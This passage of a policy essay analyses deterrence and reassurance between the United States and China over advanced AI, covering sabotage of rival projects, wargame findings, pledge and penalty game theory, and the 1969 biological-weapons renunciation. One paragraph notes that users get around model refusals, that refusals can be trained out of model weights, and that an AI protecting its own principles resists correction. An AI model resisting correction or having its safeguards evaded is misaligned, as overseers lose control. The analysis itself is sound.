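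Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some deterrence themselves. They list preventive war among the risks of racing, and think it especially likely if a state can't credibly promise not to dominate others. They also argue that a state can influence whether its rival races, mainly through cooperation and "perhaps" through carefully crafted deterrence. They mainly object to people who treat the rival's decision to race as settled, as Bessent did in September 2026.

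### How the target would interpret sabotage and respond

Hendrycks and Khoja want each act of sabotage on the lower steps of the ladder to communicate "rising discomfort" and show a willingness to go further. They also write that MAIM doesn't depend on the target knowing who was responsible, because the mere risk of disruption deters.

It is hard for a state to show resolve through sabotage while keeping the sabotage deniable. If a training run fails and engineers blame a software fault, they will repair it and continue without learning anything about a foreign government's resolve. If they find evidence of sabotage, they might suspect a rival company, a criminal group or a different country. To show resolve, the saboteur has to let the target know who did it and why, which gives up deniability and some of the surprise it would need for a second attack. China faced the same problem when it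 secretly moved troops into Korea in 1950, because hiding them preserved surprise but kept the United States from seeing China's resolve.

The target would probably respond by protecting itself, and the two sides could interpret this so differently that they enter another of Jervis's spirals. MAIM's supporters advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. If a state does so anyway, after refusing inspections and ignoring earlier sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this as "ample confirmation" that it is belligerent. But a state that only feared attack would also harden its data centres, particularly if someone had just sabotaged one. Better security also keeps out thieves and other criminals, and American laboratories have good reason to want it after Chinese developers copied their models on a large scale. Refusing every kind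 of inspection is stronger evidence of bad intent than hardening, though a government might refuse because it feared exposing military secrets.

Other RAND researchers recommend protecting AI from attack, which MAIM's supporters warn against. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the AI industry more resilient, so that nobody would gain much by attacking it. Mazarr also wants to disperse, hide and defend AI systems, alongside promises not to attack a rival's. He thinks the Cold War never became open war because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, and that MAIM would reverse that logic by keeping both sides permanently vulnerable.

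Their advice is better for preventing a mistaken attack, because a government has less reason to act on a doubtful warning if sabotage would achieve little. But if a state really is building something intolerable, protecting its project would make it harder to stop. Which advice is safer depends on how likely a sudden and decisive lead is. Mazarr thinks such a lead is very unlikely, and much of his case relies on that forecast.

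### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI would keep deterrence but move the red line to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Satellites can detect data centres, and only a few factories can make the best chips, so the two sides would argue less about whether either had crossed the line. A state would also have more time to respond.

The disadvantage of this line is that it would restrict much more than superintelligence. Countries need large data centres for medicine, weather forecasting and online shopping, and MIRI accepts that its proposal would delay some of AI's benefits. Both countries have also built many of these data centres already. A line set above their current capacity might come too late, while a lower one would require at least one of them to dismantle some of what it has. Governments resist giving up what they already hold, as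 Iraq did when it refused to withdraw from Kuwait.

The two sides would also have to agree first on where the red line is. MIRI points to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That threat is as violent as anything on MAIM's escalation ladder, but it would enforce a rule that governments had already agreed on, so a rival would at least know what it was forbidden to build. Neither Washington nor Beijing has come close to accepting such a rule.

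### What players and models do in a simulated race

Strategy exercises give some idea of how officials might behave. In the tabletop games described by MIRI, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both projects. MIRI, which calls its sample limited, had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth in the model, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the model less stable.

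If real governments behaved this way, sabotage would soon lose its value as a warning. A laboratory that suffered interference every month could not tell a routine attack from one meant to signal that it had crossed a line.

Beliefs about time also influence what players recommend. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for officials, executives and others. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one set, participants' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought it had to respond to the development of an AGI, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought it would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. People with the same facts can therefore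 have very different red lines, and those who think the least time is left would also skip the reviews that might catch a false alarm.

A separate RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached a compatible conclusion. The newsletter Import AI quotes its finding that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever gets there first. Import AI warns that explaining powerful AI to policymakers might therefore make them more willing to attack. These expectations also make American race talk more dangerous. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, gives voters a reason to support American companies and Chinese readers a reason to stop those companies by force.

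In another exercise, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players acted as the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly identifying who was behind the attack was one of the main things they needed to do to shape an international response. Officials in a laboratory's home country would need to do the same after sabotage, and might have less time.

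The RAND players were advising an American president, so they reveal little about Beijing. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with teams from both countries. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation can't show how common such misreadings are, and players in a game don't face real consequences. But MAIM requires a rival to read a damaging attack on its most valuable industry as a measured warning, which is harder to convey than restraint.

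### Whether any government has declared such a red line

No government appears to have said publicly that it would sabotage a rival's AI project if the project passed some threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect opinion to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. MIRI asks why neither country has gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage, but does not answer the question.

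Mazarr's plausible answer is that neither side has felt close to the kind of defeat that would justify an attack. American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He wrote this before the 2026 summits and before Qiushi warned of an "intelligence explosion". Chinese leaders may since have become more worried about superintelligence, but neither Qiushi's article nor the summit texts contain a threat.

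A government could have drawn a red line in private, but a rival that didn't know about it wouldn't be deterred, as with Britain's secret submarine in 1977. The public silence is weak evidence that either country would let the other build superintelligence unopposed, because a state may not issue a warning until late. China's private warning in 1950 came only days before the Americans crossed the 38th parallel.

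## Proposals to show restraint with powerful AI

A government that fears a preventive attack on its AI projects can threaten to retaliate, but it can also try to make its rivals less afraid. In February 2026, Patell and Guest studied how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They conclude that this would be very hard if a rival felt sure that the advantage was coming and that Washington wanted to use it. A rival with doubts about either would need much less reassurance. But rivals may disbelieve a sincere act of restraint, as Soviet officials reportedly did when the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969.

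Some Americans may object to reassuring an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that restraint would serve American interests, since a war with a major power would badly damage the United States even if it won. They note that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

### A promise between two states

Patell and Guest describe the problem as a game between state A, which is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival, state B. A restrained A would gain nothing by dominating B, while an aggressive A would gain a great deal. A knows which type it is, but B has only an estimate. The game has three steps:

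1. A pledges restraint and accepts a penalty, m, for breaking the pledge.
2. B either attacks A or waits.
3. If B has waited, A gains its advantage and either dominates B or keeps the pledge.

| Outcome | Restrained A gets | Aggressive A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −c | −c | −c |
| B waits and A dominates it | −m | V_D − m | −V_B |
| B waits and A keeps the pledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

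c is each state's loss from a war, V_D is an aggressive A's gain from dominating B, and V_B is B's loss from being dominated. V_B is larger than c, so B would rather fight than let A dominate it.

Once an aggressive A has its advantage, it gets V_D − m from dominating B and 0 from keeping the pledge. It therefore keeps the pledge only if m, the penalty for breaking it, is at least as large as V_D, the value of domination. A restrained A keeps the pledge regardless. If the penalty is large enough, neither type would dominate B, so B waits. Both types make the pledge because B would attack without it.

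Suppose dominating state B is worth 100 to an aggressive state A. If A would lose 30 by breaking the pledge, it still gains 70 overall by dominating B. B can work this out, so it learns nothing from the pledge. If A would lose 100 or more, it has no reason to break the pledge, even if it is aggressive.

Even a pledge that works does not show B whether A is aggressive or restrained, because both types would make it. B therefore has to rely entirely on the penalty. Patell and Guest find an exception if an aggressive A would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. If the penalty were large enough, such a state would refuse to make the pledge, and B would learn its type from the refusal. But B would then attack, so the information would not prevent a war.

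### Why sunk costs do not reassure

State A might instead try to prove its good intentions by accepting a loss now. This can work in a dispute over territory, but it fails in Patell and Guest's game because an aggressive state has more to gain from being believed than a well-intentioned one.

Suppose that a war would cost A 10 and that domination is again worth 100 to an aggressive A. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to prevent B's attack, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive A would pay up to 110, because it avoids the war and can then dominate B. An aggressive A would therefore pay any price that a restrained A would, so paying it doesn't show B that A is restrained. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Of the four kinds of costly signal, only tying hands and reducible costs can deter an aggressive A, because their cost depends on A's later conduct.

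Some of the AI signals that CSET has listed, such as building facilities to test models, are weak evidence of restraint. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would build such facilities too, because it would also want reliable models. Patell and Guest acknowledge that spending might help indirectly, if voters were angrier about a broken promise after paying for it.

### How much reassurance is enough

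B may have reason not to attack even if it is uncertain of A's restraint. Suppose, using invented figures, that B would lose 10 by attacking and 50 if A came to dominate it. If B waits, its expected loss is 50 times the chance that A will dominate it. B therefore does better to attack only if it puts that chance above 10/50, or 20%.

As in the earlier example of false alarms, an attack that works only half the time doubles the threshold, here to 40%. If a government was sure of success and considered domination ten times as bad, at 500, it would attack at a chance of only 2%.

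B may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that A will get it first. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that A will get it first. B then sees a 30% chance that A will gain the advantage, and A might still choose not to use it. The next table keeps the original 20% threshold.

| Chance that A will gain a decisive advantage, in B's view | Highest chance that A would use it at which B still waits |
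|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 20% or less | 100% |

In the bottom row, A doesn't need to reassure B. At 30%, a modest gesture might be enough if, for example, it lowered B's estimate of A's aggression from 75% to 65%. This is why Patell and Guest consider restraint more practical than it first appears in their game.

But these doubts may not last. If A's models keep improving, B's estimate could rise from 30% to 90% within a few years, and a pledge that was once adequate would no longer be enough. A government that boasts about its lead, as Trump did in September 2026, also reduces the doubt that protects it.

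Patell and Guest add that B might expect A's advantage to be temporary, in which case B would have to trust A only until it caught up. That would help B feel safe, but it could also tempt A to use the advantage before losing it.

### Growing power and changing minds

A has to keep its promise in a world that its own success will have transformed. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Today the United States needs allies, trade and a tolerable reputation, so its good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it would behave if it needed none of them. Penalties also deter less. A fine of 100 billion dollars is large today but might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. In the game, V_D could grow while m stayed the same.

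The type-shift problem is that A's government may change its mind, or voters may replace it. Suppose B sees a 10% chance that A's government is already aggressive, and a 15% chance that a restrained government will become aggressive before the advantage arrives. B would tolerate either risk alone, but together they give a 23.5% chance of an aggressive A (10%, plus 15% of the remaining 90%). That is enough to make B attack if it is sure that A will gain the advantage and that an aggressive A would use it.

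The second problem depends on the first, because a change of government endangers B only when the penalty for breaking the pledge has become smaller than the gain from domination. A penalty larger than that gain would deter even a government that had turned aggressive, so a durable penalty would be worth more to B than trustworthy officials.

### Why promises are harder to believe than threats

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues more generally that reassurance is usually harder to make credible than coercive bargaining claims. To reassure a rival, a state must convince it that their goals are compatible, whereas a state seeking a better offer wants the rival to think their goals conflict sharply.

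Growing power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its promises of restraint harder to believe. A rising state that is willing to fight while it is weak will probably be more willing once it is strong, but one that cooperates while it is weak may only be waiting. American observers faced this difficulty with China in the early 2000s, when even a hostile China would have had good reason to cooperate while its economy grew. With AI, China could have the same doubt about the United States. The United States is already very powerful, so others can judge it by its long record, but a decisive advantage would remove limits that it has always faced.

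Honest states also risk more by offering reassurance than by making threats. A state that means to carry out a threat loses nothing by making it publicly, because it will never have to back down. But a peaceful state that limits its weapons becomes more vulnerable to all countries, including those it was not trying to reassure. If the United States gave up some military uses of AI to calm China, it would also have less protection against Russia. Honest states may therefore offer only small gestures, which dishonest states can easily copy.

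The third difficulty is working out the motive behind a hostile act. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, and national identity. Some of these threaten American interests much more than others, and an ambitious China would have reason to stress the less threatening ones. Beijing has a similar problem with American chip controls. Washington says they protect its security, but it would say the same if it wanted to keep China permanently behind.

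Yoder also cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for breaking threats, or did not punish them at all. But Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei that found such penalties could make assurances credible. Yoder doesn't rule out reassurance. One suggestion is that the worried state adopt some limited containment whatever its rival does, so that the rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. For China, that could mean continuing to build its own chips and models while talking to Washington. However, an American government that expected gratitude for its restraint might take this as a rejection.

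### Rules for AI systems and the people who use them

Patell and Guest propose several measures that the United States could begin soon. The most novel is a change to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. Developers could add a rule that their systems must respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. A system that followed the rule would refuse to help plan an attack meant to subjugate another state.

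The modest form of this proposal is a public promise that officials would find slightly awkward to withdraw, particularly if changing the document containing it required a public process. In the ambitious form, every American AI system would always refuse to be used for domination, so the government could not use AI that way even if it wanted to. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, because it would remove an option rather than penalize it. It would avoid the need to find a large enough penalty, but nobody knows how to build it.

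Training does not reliably make models follow their specifications, and users often find ways around refusals. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply train the refusals away. A system that refused to plan an attack might still help with ordinary research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the rule against planning attacks. Developers could try to make each system pass the rule to the next, but a system that protects its own principles is harder to correct if those principles are wrong, so a government that reassured its rival this way could make its AI less safe for everyone.

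Other measures would bind officials. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, including a covert one, and the Pentagon could stop using the rules that let it disclose some secret weapons programmes to only a handful of legislators. A bill introduced in 2014 required consultation for combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but an attack with advanced AI could be over much sooner. Some of these reforms could also alarm a rival, because publishing new rules for AI-derived weapons suggests that a government expects to have them.

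The president could also appoint people with a record of caution about using force. This is easy, but it is the measure most vulnerable to the type-shift problem, because the next president can dismiss them.

### Escrow and self-limiting weapons

The other proposals would create larger penalties. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable property to a third party and forfeit that property if it broke its pledge. This is a reducible cost, and in principle the property could be valuable enough to satisfy V_D ≤ m.

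Money is poor collateral because powerful AI might make any politically acceptable sum seem small. If the arrangement returned the money on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so it would never need them back. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

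An aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The host would also gain a tempting asset and a reason to declare the pledge broken. The plan also conflicts directly with current American policy. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules to limit who could use advanced chips abroad, and the plan would require it to give up control of a large share of its own.

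Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. The owner might fake an attack to unlock such a weapon, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A simpler limit, such as a missile disabling itself over a particular country, would be easier to trust because it would depend only on the missile's location. But a rival would still worry about weapons without such limits.

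A final proposal is to damage important American assets automatically if the United States strikes first, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Sanctions that return by mistake can be lifted again, but a mistaken shutdown of military data centres could leave the country defenceless during an attack, so an enemy would have a strong reason to trigger a shutdown.

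Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept these more drastic mechanisms today. They expect more from combining several modest measures. That seems right if the rival has substantial doubts, because its estimate of the danger may need to move only a few points. Modest measures would not be enough for a rival that was certain of the danger.

### Giving up biological weapons in 1969

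On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. Over the next three years it destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists. Alibek, a former manager of the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected to the United States, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that some 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs. "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," he writes. Soviet officials noticed that a small army medical unit had begun work at Fort Detrick, the centre of the old American programme, and that it employed some of the former weapons scientists.

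In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a team of four to see former weapons buildings that cancer researchers were taking over. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the minister complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, and the building looked much as the army had left it.

By then the Soviet Union was going in the opposite direction. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. Moscow signed a treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972 and violated it from the day it took effect in 1975. Britain's draft had provided for on-site inspections, but the Americans and Soviets dropped them from the final text. The Soviet signature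 is a real example of the problem in Patell and Guest's game, in which a state that intended to cheat made the same pledge as everyone else because breaking it carried little risk.

Nixon's decision was sincere, but it gave up little. Wright points out that it covered the weapons with the least military use, while the United States kept the herbicides and tear gas it was using in Vietnam. In an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, the biologist Matthew Meselson said that the United States already had nuclear weapons and had no reason to develop another way of destroying whole countries that others could copy. Soviet leaders could have reasoned that the United States had given up something it did not need, or that a government with a secret replacement would also burn its old stocks in front of reporters. Destroying the stocks could not rule out a secret replacement, because the United States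 would lose them whether or not it had one.

### Who in Moscow disbelieved it

Soviet disbelief may not have been as sincere or as widespread as Alibek's "we" suggests. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed former scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had attended KGB briefings claiming that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false. Alibek came to believe that the most senior officials had always known, and used the story to give people like him a sense of urgency.

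Some influential Soviets stood to gain from the claim that the United States had lied about renouncing biological weapons. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics until 1964. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up and could get it by promising weapons. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare, had colleagues who thought his programme was useless, and the American renunciation could have strengthened their case. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, Smirnov probably responded that the Americans had lied and moved the work to companies and universities.

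If the top officials knew the truth, they understood Nixon's signal but did not change what they did. Unlike in Korea or the Falklands, the problem would not have been a misreading, and more proof would not have helped much because the people with the best evidence had reasons to ignore it. Officials in Beijing whose budgets depend on an American threat could resist an American pledge about AI in the same way. A government can reduce a rival's honest uncertainty, but it has little influence over which of the rival's officials benefit from distrust.

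### Messages from a double agent

The United States also gave Moscow a reason to doubt Nixon's announcement that it would end its offensive biological programme. Leitenberg reports that from 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead the Soviet Union about American chemical and biological research. After the announcement, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the programme was secretly continuing. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

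It is uncertain how much harm the deception did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas published a history of the Soviet programme in 2012, and Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes it as saying that the deception "may have led to" the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. FAS's review of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, reports the milder claim that the messages may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the messages had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

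These judgements are compatible if the messages influenced the anthrax work but not the larger decision. The timing allows some effect, because the Central Committee approved the expansion within months of the last messages. But Leitenberg based his conclusion on interviews. The Central Committee papers he obtained date from 1986 to 1992 and do not mention the deception. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work. The deception was probably not the main cause of the Soviet programme, though it helped those who wanted one.

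It was a bad mistake even if it had no effect, because an agency that had not coordinated with the rest of the government was contradicting the president's most important arms-control promise. The same could happen with AI, since military and intelligence agencies often want a rival to overestimate their capabilities. A false rumour about a secret American model might seem useful to one office while another was trying to persuade Beijing that no such model existed.

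### Two tours of inspection

Alibek saw inspections from both sides in 1991. In January he helped host a Western delegation's tour of Soviet laboratories, having ordered two of the main sites disinfected before it arrived. At one of them, a guide said he had lost the key to a room and then that its light bulb was out. When a visitor produced a torch, the guide tried to grab it. Explosive tests had pitted the walls, but the guide said workmen had caused the damage while hammering a door into place. The Soviet hosts later reported that the visitors had grown suspicious but could prove nothing.

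In December Alibek joined a Soviet delegation to the United States. At Fort Detrick the visitors demanded to see a building they suspected was a test chamber. It held salt for the winter roads, which one of them tasted to make sure. At other sites they saw rusty doors, cracked insulation and thick dust. Alibek became convinced that the Americans had stopped making biological weapons. The military officers on the trip did not, and one of them stopped the bus in Arkansas to climb a water tower.

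Inspection helped. It changed the mind of Alibek, an expert who for years had not believed Nixon, and it gave the Western visitors good reason to distrust their hosts. But nobody could visit every building in either country. Alibek acknowledged that the Americans might have had secret sites elsewhere, and an officer determined to believe in them could always name another place to look.

### What inspectors could establish about AI

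A rival checking an American pledge about AI would have to confirm both that the American systems it knows about can't or won't help with domination and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. According to Patell and Guest, the tools for testing the first claim are still at an early stage, and the United States could retrain a model after the inspectors had left. Confirming the second would require tracking much of the country's computing power.

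Even imperfect inspections can prevent a war. Suppose, again with invented figures, that B initially sees a 30% chance that A is hiding a project meant for domination, and will attack if its estimate stays above 20%. If A is honest, it always passes an inspection.

- If B sees only the sites that A offers, a cheating A might pass 90% of the time. B's estimate falls only to 28%, and it attacks.
- If B can choose the sites and track computing power, a cheating A might pass 50% of the time. B's estimate falls to 18%, and it waits.

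The second inspection misses half of all cheats and still keeps the peace, but only because an honest A always passes. American laboratories have trade secrets to protect, so even an honest United States might refuse inspectors access to some rooms. If an honest A failed the second inspection 20% of the time for this reason, B's estimate of the chance that A is cheating would be 21% after a pass, just high enough for B to attack, and 52% after a failure. B would then attack whether A passed or failed, and about half of the states that failed would be honest. Before inviting inspectors, a government would therefore have to decide which secrets it was willing to let a rival see, because the rival could not easily tell whether a refusal protected a weapon or a trade secret.
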